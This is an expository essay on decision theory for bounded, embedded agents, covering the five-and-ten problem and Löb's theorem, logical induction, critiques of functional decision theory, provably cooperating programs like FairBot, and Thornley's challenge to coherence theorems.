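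*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates what this means for decisions with an agent who can have either 60 cents or a number of dollars equal to a very remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard theory, she should work out the digit and take the larger amount, but no computer could work out a remote enough digit. If she cannot predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 60 cents, since the other option is worth 50 cents on average. But an agent who obeys the laws of probability cannot reason this way, because she never assigns a probability of one half to a digit of π being 1.

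The philosopher David Danks discussed the third assumption at the Cambridge workshop whose program DECISION-AI published. He pointed out that decision theory and most AI methods both rely on a person to specify the goals, the possible actions and the contexts in which the system is appropriate. As a machine becomes more autonomous, it has to specify more of these itself.

### What an idealization is for

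In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, imagine a programmer who complains that nobody could ever run a theorist's algorithm. The theorist answers that she never meant anyone to run it, and that she wants to understand something that will also matter for the algorithms people do run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, and object to an idealization only when it removes what they are trying to understand.

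In a normative theory, an idealization also provides a standard for recognizing mistakes. Someone who thinks rain and wind together are more likely than rain has made a mistake, and the laws of probability explain why, even though nobody obeys those laws perfectly.

Demski and Garrabrant compare two agents to show what the standard models leave out. Alexei is playing a video game, and his only contact with it is through seeing the screen and pressing buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to change. She is smaller than that world and cannot hold an accurate model of it. The world may contain copies of her, so it is unclear where she ends and her surroundings begin. She is made of the same materials as everything else, and she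 can study and alter herself.

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, resembles Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains an agent like it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because it assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. The most obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. According to the paper, researchers had usually assumed without proof that this fails.

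### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that gets this wrong because it reasons about itself. The program has access to its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whichever bill the program takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and the $10 if it finds no such proof before its time runs out.

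One would expect it to find no such proof. That it does find one follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. With □ standing for "it is provable that", this is:

□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument is then:

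1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can follow steps 1 to 4, so it can prove this.
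6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

What the agent has proved is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic that alone makes the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking does not help, because a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

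They also consider an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about what each bill yields. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But suppose someone rewrites the universe's code to make it harder to predict, while keeping the payoffs the same. The honest proof becomes longer and the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

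The failure does not depend on unlimited computation, since the agent searches for only a finite time. Logical omniscience would make the failure unavoidable, because an omniscient agent that knows its own code also knows what it will do. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that giving up omniscience does not remove the problem. The mistake is to assume that the agent stands outside its decision problem and can look up an outcome for each act on its list. Alexei can ask what the game does for any button, whichever one he is going to press, but Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world, which contains only that one choice.

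Many philosophers would say that the program has used the wrong kind of "if". On the causal theories of Stalnaker and of Gibbard and Harper, the program should consider what it would get if it took the $10, which is $10. We can imagine the machine malfunctioning and grabbing the larger bill, just as Schwarz imagines a broken calculator. This diagnosis seems right, but it does not explain how the program could work out which conditionals of this kind are true. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the answer looks easy to us because we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work".

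People also make this choice correctly, even though they are part of the world they are reasoning about. A woman who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that taking the $5 would be worse. Demski and Garrabrant use the case because nobody can yet specify how people reason when they choose correctly, not because they expect advanced machines to take the $5.

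Two simple repairs do not fully work. The designer could make the agent slightly unsure of its situation, but if it is 95 percent confident that it is in the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof may still work for that case. She could instead make the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns from experience that the $10 bill is worth $10. This solves the five-and-ten problem but can teach the agent the wrong lesson in other problems. Suppose it applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer cannot foresee an occasional random theft, so the theft may go unpunished, and the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it then stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

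### Predicting one's own choice

Philosophers have their own debate about agents who know what they are going to do. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that deliberating agents should not assign probabilities to the acts they are considering, and Isaac Levi later defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) ask whether someone can be 70 percent confident that she will do something while choosing whether to do it.

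One argument for Levi's thesis uses Frank Ramsey's idea of measuring belief by willingness to bet. If a woman can bet that she will raise her hand, she can accept almost any odds and then raise it, so her betting shows what she wants to do and not how likely she thought it was. Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, accept that the thesis holds in a model of this kind, but say it fails in a trivial extension of the model. They trace Joyce's rejection of the thesis to his choice of terms such as "intention" and "belief", and conclude that such disagreements are often verbal.

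Others see a real dispute over whether deliberation crowds out prediction. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) answers arguments that it does, which are based on agency, betting and decision theory itself. Levi defended the thesis against Wlodek Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a person's view of her own future need not rest on evidence that she reliably does what she has reason to do. On this account, she may go directly from her reasons to a decision, which is already a view of what will happen, until something shows that she is wrong.

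In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell connects this debate to the halting problem in computer science. The halting problem is the question of whether a single program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that none can. The usual proof constructs a program that does the opposite of whatever the supposed predictor predicts. Askell observes that people who meet a conflict of this sort generally deny either that the prediction is possible or that acting against it is. She sees nothing fallacious in agents using beliefs about their own future acts when they deliberate, even if they then predict themselves wrongly or act against their preferences.

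Oesterheld and colleagues describe a decision with this structure. An agent can take either 50 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic, logically omniscient agent cannot choose the option it knows to be best. If it knows that it will take the 50 cents, it knows that the ticket is worth $1 and prefers the ticket. If it knows that it will take the ticket, it knows that the ticket is worthless and prefers the 50 cents.

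That argument assumes the ticket's value stays fixed while the agent considers taking it. A follower of EDT would ask what the ticket is worth given that she takes it, find that it is worthless, and take the 50 cents. But if she is omniscient, she is already certain that she will not take the ticket, so conditioning on taking it with the usual formula requires dividing by zero. Levi and Spohn could answer that she should not have been certain of this while deliberating.

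Their answer has a counterpart in engineering. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure it will take an action takes a different one, which in effect builds Levi's thesis into the machine. However, a thesis about what deliberators may believe does not prevent a program from proving theorems about its own code. The program in the five-and-ten problem acts on a conditional, and it can do so without ever concluding "I will take the $5". To follow Levi, a designer would have to specify which theorems the program may not use.

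### Uncertainty about logic

Emmy has time for only a few of the calculations relevant to her choices, so she is often unsure what follows from what she already knows. The statistician I. J. Good saw in 1950 that probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rules so that B has to be at least as probable as A only once the agent knows that A implies B.

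Philosophers of science came to the problem through Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known long before Einstein that the orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions. General relativity explained the difference, and scientists counted this as strong evidence for the theory. But on the usual Bayesian account, a fact people are already certain of cannot make any theory more probable. This is the problem of old evidence. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, proposes that scientists had learned a logical fact, namely that the theory implied the old observation. An agent can learn this only if she was unsure of it before. Jeffrey, who had developed one of the standard models, built on Garber's treatment in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* to address the logical learning that those models leave out.

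These proposals allow agents to be uncertain about logic but do not settle how confident they should be before they have a proof. Giving every sentence a starting probability and updating on each new theorem does not work well either. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computer can assign probabilities consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory of arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant report that an agent who updates in this way may swing between high and low probabilities forever. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a related point, that Good's "dynamic probabilities" (estimates that change as a reasoner thinks for longer) cannot obey the standard axioms.

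The theory of logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed at MIRI, starts from a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The reasoner sets the price of each share, and that price is the probability it assigns to the sentence. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares based on the prices, and the reasoner has to trade with them at those prices.

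Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover reaches that sentence on the tenth day. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk, and after that makes 50 cents a day indefinitely. This trader exploits the market, which means roughly that it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

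A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficient if its daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The criterion weakens an old argument for the laws of probability, which says that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells had noted that this standard is too demanding, because a bookmaker can exploit an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent does not. Garrabrant and colleagues protect the reasoner only against bookmakers with limited computing power, which is the kind of weakening that Hacking and Eells had called for.

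The main theorem is that a computer can meet the criterion, whichever theorem prover it works with. Roughly, the algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and searches each day for prices at which that trader would not trade. The amount each trader buys or sells must change gradually as prices change. This avoids paradoxes such as the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders would buy it, but at 50 cents or more it is false and they would sell. If their trades change gradually, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

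Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any reasoner who meets the criterion has several other properties. Its probabilities converge over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. It learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For large n, the reasoner is nearly certain by day n that the program's output for the number n will be one of these, even if the calculation will take centuries. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to each remote digit being a 7. It also has accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities.

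Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is far too slow to use, and it cannot choose which questions to spend time on. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. A more serious gap for decision theory concerns counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something impossible were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say sensibly what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof in 1994, logic alone implies that anything would follow. Garrabrant and colleagues expect their reasoner to have sensible views about such questions before a proof but cannot guarantee that it will afterwards. An agent that has proved what it is going to do has the same problem with its other options, because logic alone now implies that anything would follow from taking them.

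MacAskill doubted that the probabilities FDT needs could exist, because any probability function assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. Demski replied, in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that logical induction largely answers this objection. But he conceded that it has so far yielded only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional", which is closer to EDT than to what FDT requires. This is the probability of an outcome given that the agent's algorithm produces a certain output. Using it sometimes leads to the same choices as FDT, but in XOR blackmail a householder who used it would pay after opening the letter, as followers of EDT do.

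Demski said the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals would seem damning to him if some other approach could do without one. He thinks none can, and that even EDT has to explain how an agent should choose when it can prove what it will do. He allowed that a defender of EDT might instead show that such cases never arise for an agent that a computer could run. Levi's thesis would not be enough to show this, because it does not limit what a program can prove.

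### Agents who learn what pays

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid these conditionals by considering agents who face a long series of decisions and learn from their rewards. The agent estimates what it will get from each choice it makes. It also has a stock of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" has to meet two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
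- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent tests it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it forever only if its total shortfall in these tests grows without limit.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem, these requirements correct a mistaken belief about the untried bill and lead the agent to the right choice. Suppose the agent takes the $5 every day and expects $5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises $10 exceeds that estimate, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields exactly $10, so the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually expect at least $10. Since its estimates may not exceed its rewards, it ends up taking the $10 almost every time.

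Similar reasoning shows that the agent learns to take the 50 cents over the ticket, and a sure 60 cents over a reward that depends on a digit of π it cannot predict. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle on other outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends. They had considered combining logical induction with ordinary expected utility maximization, but this fails because of the problem with counterfactuals. Random choices would fix it, but they do not think rationality should require them.

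Oesterheld and colleagues' requirements constrain the agent only in the long run. The agent may choose badly a million times first, so the requirements don't determine what it should do in a single decision such as Bomb. A causal decision theorist will also object that the agent would have received $1,000 more in every round of Newcomb's problem by taking both boxes. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave the rewards of untaken options undefined. This lets them avoid FDT's impossible suppositions, but the causal decision theorist's objection can't be stated or answered within their theory.

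Other work on limited reasoners has less to do with Newcomb's problem. Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, described two approaches in his abstract for the DECISION-AI workshop. One subtracts from an agent's utility for the computation it uses, so a better answer may not be worth the time it takes. The other limits what agents can compute, typically by treating them as simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. In joint work with Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman, Halpern used the first approach to show how people who see the same evidence could rationally reach opposite conclusions. *ARCHES* cites earlier work by Halpern and Pass as an example of theories that still use ordinary probabilities for unfinished calculations, despite Good's point. At the same workshop, the philosopher Thomas Icard asked why random choice is everywhere in the design of artificial agents but has almost no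 role in traditional Bayesian theory.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian treat the choice of program as the designer's problem. A program is "bounded-optimal", roughly, if no other program that the same machine can run would do better. Their approach is close to Kumar and Kokotajlo's project of working out which procedures to install. Oesterheld and colleagues note that bounded-optimal programs are generally hard to design, and that a predictable designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent.

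### Whether rationality itself changes

One could hold that the standard models describe what rationality requires, and that Emmy's limits affect only how closely she can approach it. The five-and-ten problem supports this view, perhaps more than the people who posed it may have intended. Everyone agrees that the program should take the $10, because $10 is more than $5. The case shows that we don't fully know how to build a reasoner, but we still use the standard models to judge the program's choice a mistake.

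The bet on π is harder for this view to handle. If the remote digit is 1, an omniscient agent bets on the digit. It would be strange to call a person irrational for taking the 60 cents when no available method could have told her what the digit was. A defender of the standard models could say that she acted wrongly but blamelessly. However, decision theory uses probabilities because it is meant to guide people who do not know how things will turn out. If ignorance of a coin toss affects what it is rational to do, it is difficult to see why ignorance of a digit that nobody can compute should not. On this point limited agents seem to need a different standard, as Good and Savage recognized long before MIRI existed.

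That different standard does not favor FDT. I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which ignores the cost of thinking, from "type II", which takes it into account. A causal decision theorist can adopt type II rationality and still count only what her acts cause, and an evidential decision theorist can adopt it and still count only what her acts are evidence for. Pointing out that Emmy is a physical object with copies does not settle the twin prisoner's dilemma either. Demski and Garrabrant say that whether she controls both copies depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". A causal decision theorist draws it around one body and can still describe both bodies as fully part of the world.

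Embedding also creates trouble for UDT, the theory that many AI-safety researchers prefer. Demski and Garrabrant show its appeal with a card game. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability, p, that it is high. She loses p² dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that every hidden card is high, so she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she always loses 25 cents. A follower of UDT who sees a low card therefore keeps it hidden, although showing it would save her 25 cents in that round.

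Alice can work this out in advance because she knows both cards she might see. Emmy cannot list everything she might observe, and will sometimes think of possibilities that had never occurred to her. Even with a complete list, two possible acts and 100 possible observations would give her more than a million trillion trillion policies to compare. UDT also assigns this comparison to an earlier self, who knows less than the one who has to act. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge both difficulties. As they describe it, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, which is the same kind of idealization they criticize in AIXI.

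## What counts as a rigorous decision theory

Philosophers often complain that functional decision theory (FDT) is not rigorous. Its defenders can point to exact definitions and mathematical proofs from the same circle of researchers. Both may be right, because people who ask for rigor can want any of several things:

- axioms about preference, with a representation theorem that derives the theory from them;
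- definitions precise enough to yield a verdict in every case;
- proofs about what particular programs will do, where someone could actually write the programs;
- accurate use of the theories and theorems that already exist.

Academic decision theorists tend to stress axioms and the use of existing work. AI-safety decision theorists tend to stress programs, because they want to know how a machine could reach the right choice as well as which choice is right. Both groups want a theory to give verdicts. A theory can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, evidential decision theory has a representation theorem, but its usual formula leaves the value of an act undefined when the act has probability zero.

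### The theorem that FDT borrows

The axioms in a representation theorem look much weaker than "maximize expected utility". One of them is that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z. An opponent of the theory can point to a specific axiom to reject.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT as well as to causal decision theory (CDT). Joyce had argued that causal and evidential theorists agree about how to value prospects and disagree only about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate an act. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a third perspective, compatible with the rest of Joyce's framework.

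Schwarz doubts the claim that there is a theorem for functional decision theory (FDT), though he would have regarded one as optional if nobody had claimed to have it. His doubts begin with the impossible things FDT has to suppose, such as that a function which outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem outputs "two boxes" instead. He knows of no good model for supposing a mathematical falsehood.

Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods when they argue by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. No prime on the list divides the result, so the list must have left one out. In such arguments they accept whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd. Under that rule, a follower of FDT could reason like this:

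1. Suppose that the function outputs "two boxes".
2. Then at least one of two things is true: the function outputs "two boxes", or the opaque box contains a million dollars.
3. It is a fact of mathematics that the function does not output "two boxes".
4. So the opaque box contains a million dollars.

The same steps would show that the box is empty or, in Schwarz's example, that it contains a round square. FDT therefore needs a different rule that lets the prediction change without implying that the box contains a round square.

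Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people can often work out how their choices bear on other people's predictions. This is some evidence that a workable method exists. But Fiona, their imaginary follower of FDT, has a harder task than a mathematician with no proof either way, because she has to suppose that her function doesn't output "one box" when she is almost certain that it does.

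The supposition also makes her probabilities incoherent. While Fiona supposes that her function outputs "two boxes", she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she could not calculate anything. But arithmetic implies that the function outputs "one box", so she gives arithmetic a probability of 1 and one of its consequences a probability of 0, which the laws of probability forbid. She might say that, like the reasoners in the theory of logical induction, she has not worked out all the consequences of arithmetic. That would make her beliefs more understandable, but those reasoners do not fully obey the laws of probability at any given moment either.

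Joyce's theorem requires that an agent's beliefs still obey those laws after she supposes an act. It also requires that the act be certain when she supposes that she performs it. FDT violates this second condition when a blackmail victim evaluates refusing. Schwarz points out that these are the first conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem.

Treating whole policies as the options would fix the problem with blackmail, because supposing that one has a policy of refusing does make that policy certain. But the supposition would still be mathematically impossible, so the problem with the laws of probability would remain. FDT might have a representation theorem of its own, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not give one.

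### Getting a verdict

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would take any sentence of logic or mathematics and revise the agent's probabilities to fit it. They admit that nobody knows how to define this operator, so their final formula gives exact answers only after someone supplies a diagram of what depends on what. Pearl has explained how to infer CDT's diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has given a comparable account for logical dependence.

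For this reason *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes FDT as a "promissory note". MacAskill also doubts that the obvious way to fill in the details would help. He imagines that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 has radically different laws of nature, since those laws rely on mathematics. That world might contain no atoms and nothing of value, so it would not help an agent decide which box to take.

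MacAskill also objects that an object's physical workings don't settle which function it computes. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It computes the negative of each answer if the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, but the same answers as ours if they use a minus sign for positive numbers and no sign for negative ones. He therefore thinks that nothing settles whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

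The calculators are not his best example, because under either reading, what each one displays depends on the same sum, and FDT requires only that dependence. His other example is harder to answer. On many accounts of computation, a physical process computes a function whenever some way of labeling its states matches the function's steps. Some part of the American economy might then happen to compute an agent's decision function, and she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

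Schwarz also asks how much else should change when someone supposes that FDT gives different advice. Suppose FDT recommends refusing blackmailers and paying drivers who rescue people from the desert. When a blackmail victim supposes that FDT recommends paying the blackmailer, should she keep its advice about drivers fixed? If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

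Demski has said that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term. This makes its gaps easier to excuse, since a label for a family of theories doesn't have to settle every case. It also weakens some of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims, including that FDT offers "a single simple decision rule" that outperforms its rivals. A family of unfinished theories can't outperform anything until someone picks one and completes it.

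### Programs that provably cooperate

MIRI's researchers have done much better at proving things about programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. The economist Ken Binmore had suggested a similar setup in the 1980s, though he considered cooperation irrational even there.

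Earlier writers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can take advantage of it, and two copies do better than two defectors. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that a copy with a comment added to its code would defect against the original, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

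Barasz and colleagues' program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects if there isn't. As long as its formal system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. What happens between two FairBots is less obvious, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". In outline, the proof is:

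1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable.
2. Then A is provable and so is B.
3. The first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, so A is true. The second cooperates if A is provable, so B is true.
4. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, it is true. The formal system can establish this from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove "A and B" outright.
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate.

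Löb's theorem also leads the program in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill. It helps here only because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate. If two programs instead defected when they could prove that their opponent would defect, and cooperated otherwise, the same steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that they would defect against each other.

The proof works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages and, to some extent, if they use different formal systems. A version of FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough, and Critch extended Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited computing power. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument to show that a pair of FairBots is in equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain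 by submitting a different program.

Barasz and colleagues think FairBot is mistaken to cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone. They compare this to a woman with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus has in a sense cooperated with her by not mutating and putting her in the hospital, but nobody thinks she should repay it by spreading it. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

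No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible one, because for any program someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues looked for a narrower sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal and met several obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares have similar trouble defining a fair problem, where they also want to exclude opponents who punish an agent arbitrarily.

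The work was inspired by alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory, but it does not show that FDT is correct. FairBot and PrudentBot have no probabilities or utilities, and they never consider what would happen if their own functions had a different output. Their designers wrote them for a single game. A causal decision theorist who had to submit a program to that game could also choose FairBot, because her opponent will read the code and this will cause the opponent to cooperate. The proof also does not settle how such programs should bargain in games with several attractive outcomes, such as dividing a prize.

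Barasz and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." Real agents can seldom read one another's source code reliably, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. They say the theorems show that an approach that handles such problems is possible, but not that it is practical.

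### Must an agent who avoids sure losses maximize expected utility?

Schwarz also faulted the FDT paper for its use of existing theory. He thinks FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and Gauthier's 1986 proposal, but the draft he refereed mentioned neither. The 2017 version lists one of Gauthier's later works among its forerunners. A longer argument about accuracy concerns expected utility, and here the AI-safety writers are the ones appealing to theorems.

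Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues that we should expect an advanced AI to maximize expected utility because any other agent will sometimes adopt a "dominated" strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another strategy would. Suppose a man prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, which leaves him with the slice he started with and one penny less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

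Yudkowsky uses another money pump to explain why utilities and probabilities should combine as the formula requires. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that it follows a coin toss and losing the toss pays nothing. If a switch determines which option the winner of the toss gets, someone with these preferences will pay a penny before the toss to move it from the certain $1 million to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the toss, she will pay another penny to move it back.

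He concludes that an agent who does not act like an expected utility maximizer is always using dominated strategies, and he says a large family of "coherence theorems" supports this. In a footnote, he adds that his own examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than actual coherence theorems. For the real argument, he refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he does not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

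Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has worked both at Oxford and at the Center for AI Safety, checked the theorems that AI-safety writers cite. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, concludes that none of them supports the general claim. The best known is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, which proves that an agent acts like an expected utility maximizer if and only if her preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

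- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers some chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

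This theorem does not refer to dominated strategies, and neither do Savage's and Jeffrey's. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not her preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

An agent who has to choose between two options will choose one, but their preferences may still be incomplete. Thornley gives the example of a woman who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still prefers neither after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

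A money pump against her would begin with her holding the egg and a dollar. Someone offers her the album in exchange for both. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept. Next he offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album. She doesn't prefer the album either, so she may accept again, and then she has the egg back but has lost the dollar.

Thornley points out that she need not make both trades. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, she will refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Refusing does not go against her preferences, since she does not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness without ever making her act against a preference. His proof assumes that her strict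 preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which trades are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices.

### Replies to Thornley

Many AI-safety writers thought Thornley had gone too far. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied with a small theorem about an agent who can say how much she would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can pump money out of her, her preferences are not circular. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem about sure losses, but it rules out only circular preferences and does not make the agent an expected utility maximizer. The critic had also noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or just left out an assumption.

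A LessWrong commenter on Thornley's post compared its title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions can fail. The commenter also thought that hardly anyone Thornley quoted believed that every advanced AI must maximize expected utility. Thornley said he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent who fails to maximize expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least some situation. He does not seem to have invented this claim. Yudkowsky's essay makes it, and Arbital's explanatory article *Coherence theorems* describes such theorems in a similar way, though it refers to a consistent ordering of preferences rather than expected utility.

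The same commenter found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system that lacked it. Another user suggested three: a system that would need too much computation to work out complete preferences, one that imitates human values, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar circumstances.

Another reply was that decision theory concerns only outward behavior. Someone watching the woman with the album sees her keep it and refuse the egg, and can describe her as having complete preferences that favor the album. Thornley answered that predictions about an agent depend on what its preferences are about. An agent that pays to trade vanilla for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. This answer is strong because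 an observer who can choose the objects of preference afterward can describe almost any behavior as maximizing something, and the claim about AI then predicts very little.

Some AI-safety writers had already made a weaker claim. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI must obey the axioms, but they suggest that it will be under some pressure to become more coherent. Grace (2021) defends a similar view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Thornley's policy does not refute this view, but it removes one source of the pressure, because an agent that follows the policy loses nothing by leaving its preferences incomplete. One LessWrong commenter noted the drawback that the agent must remember what it has turned down.

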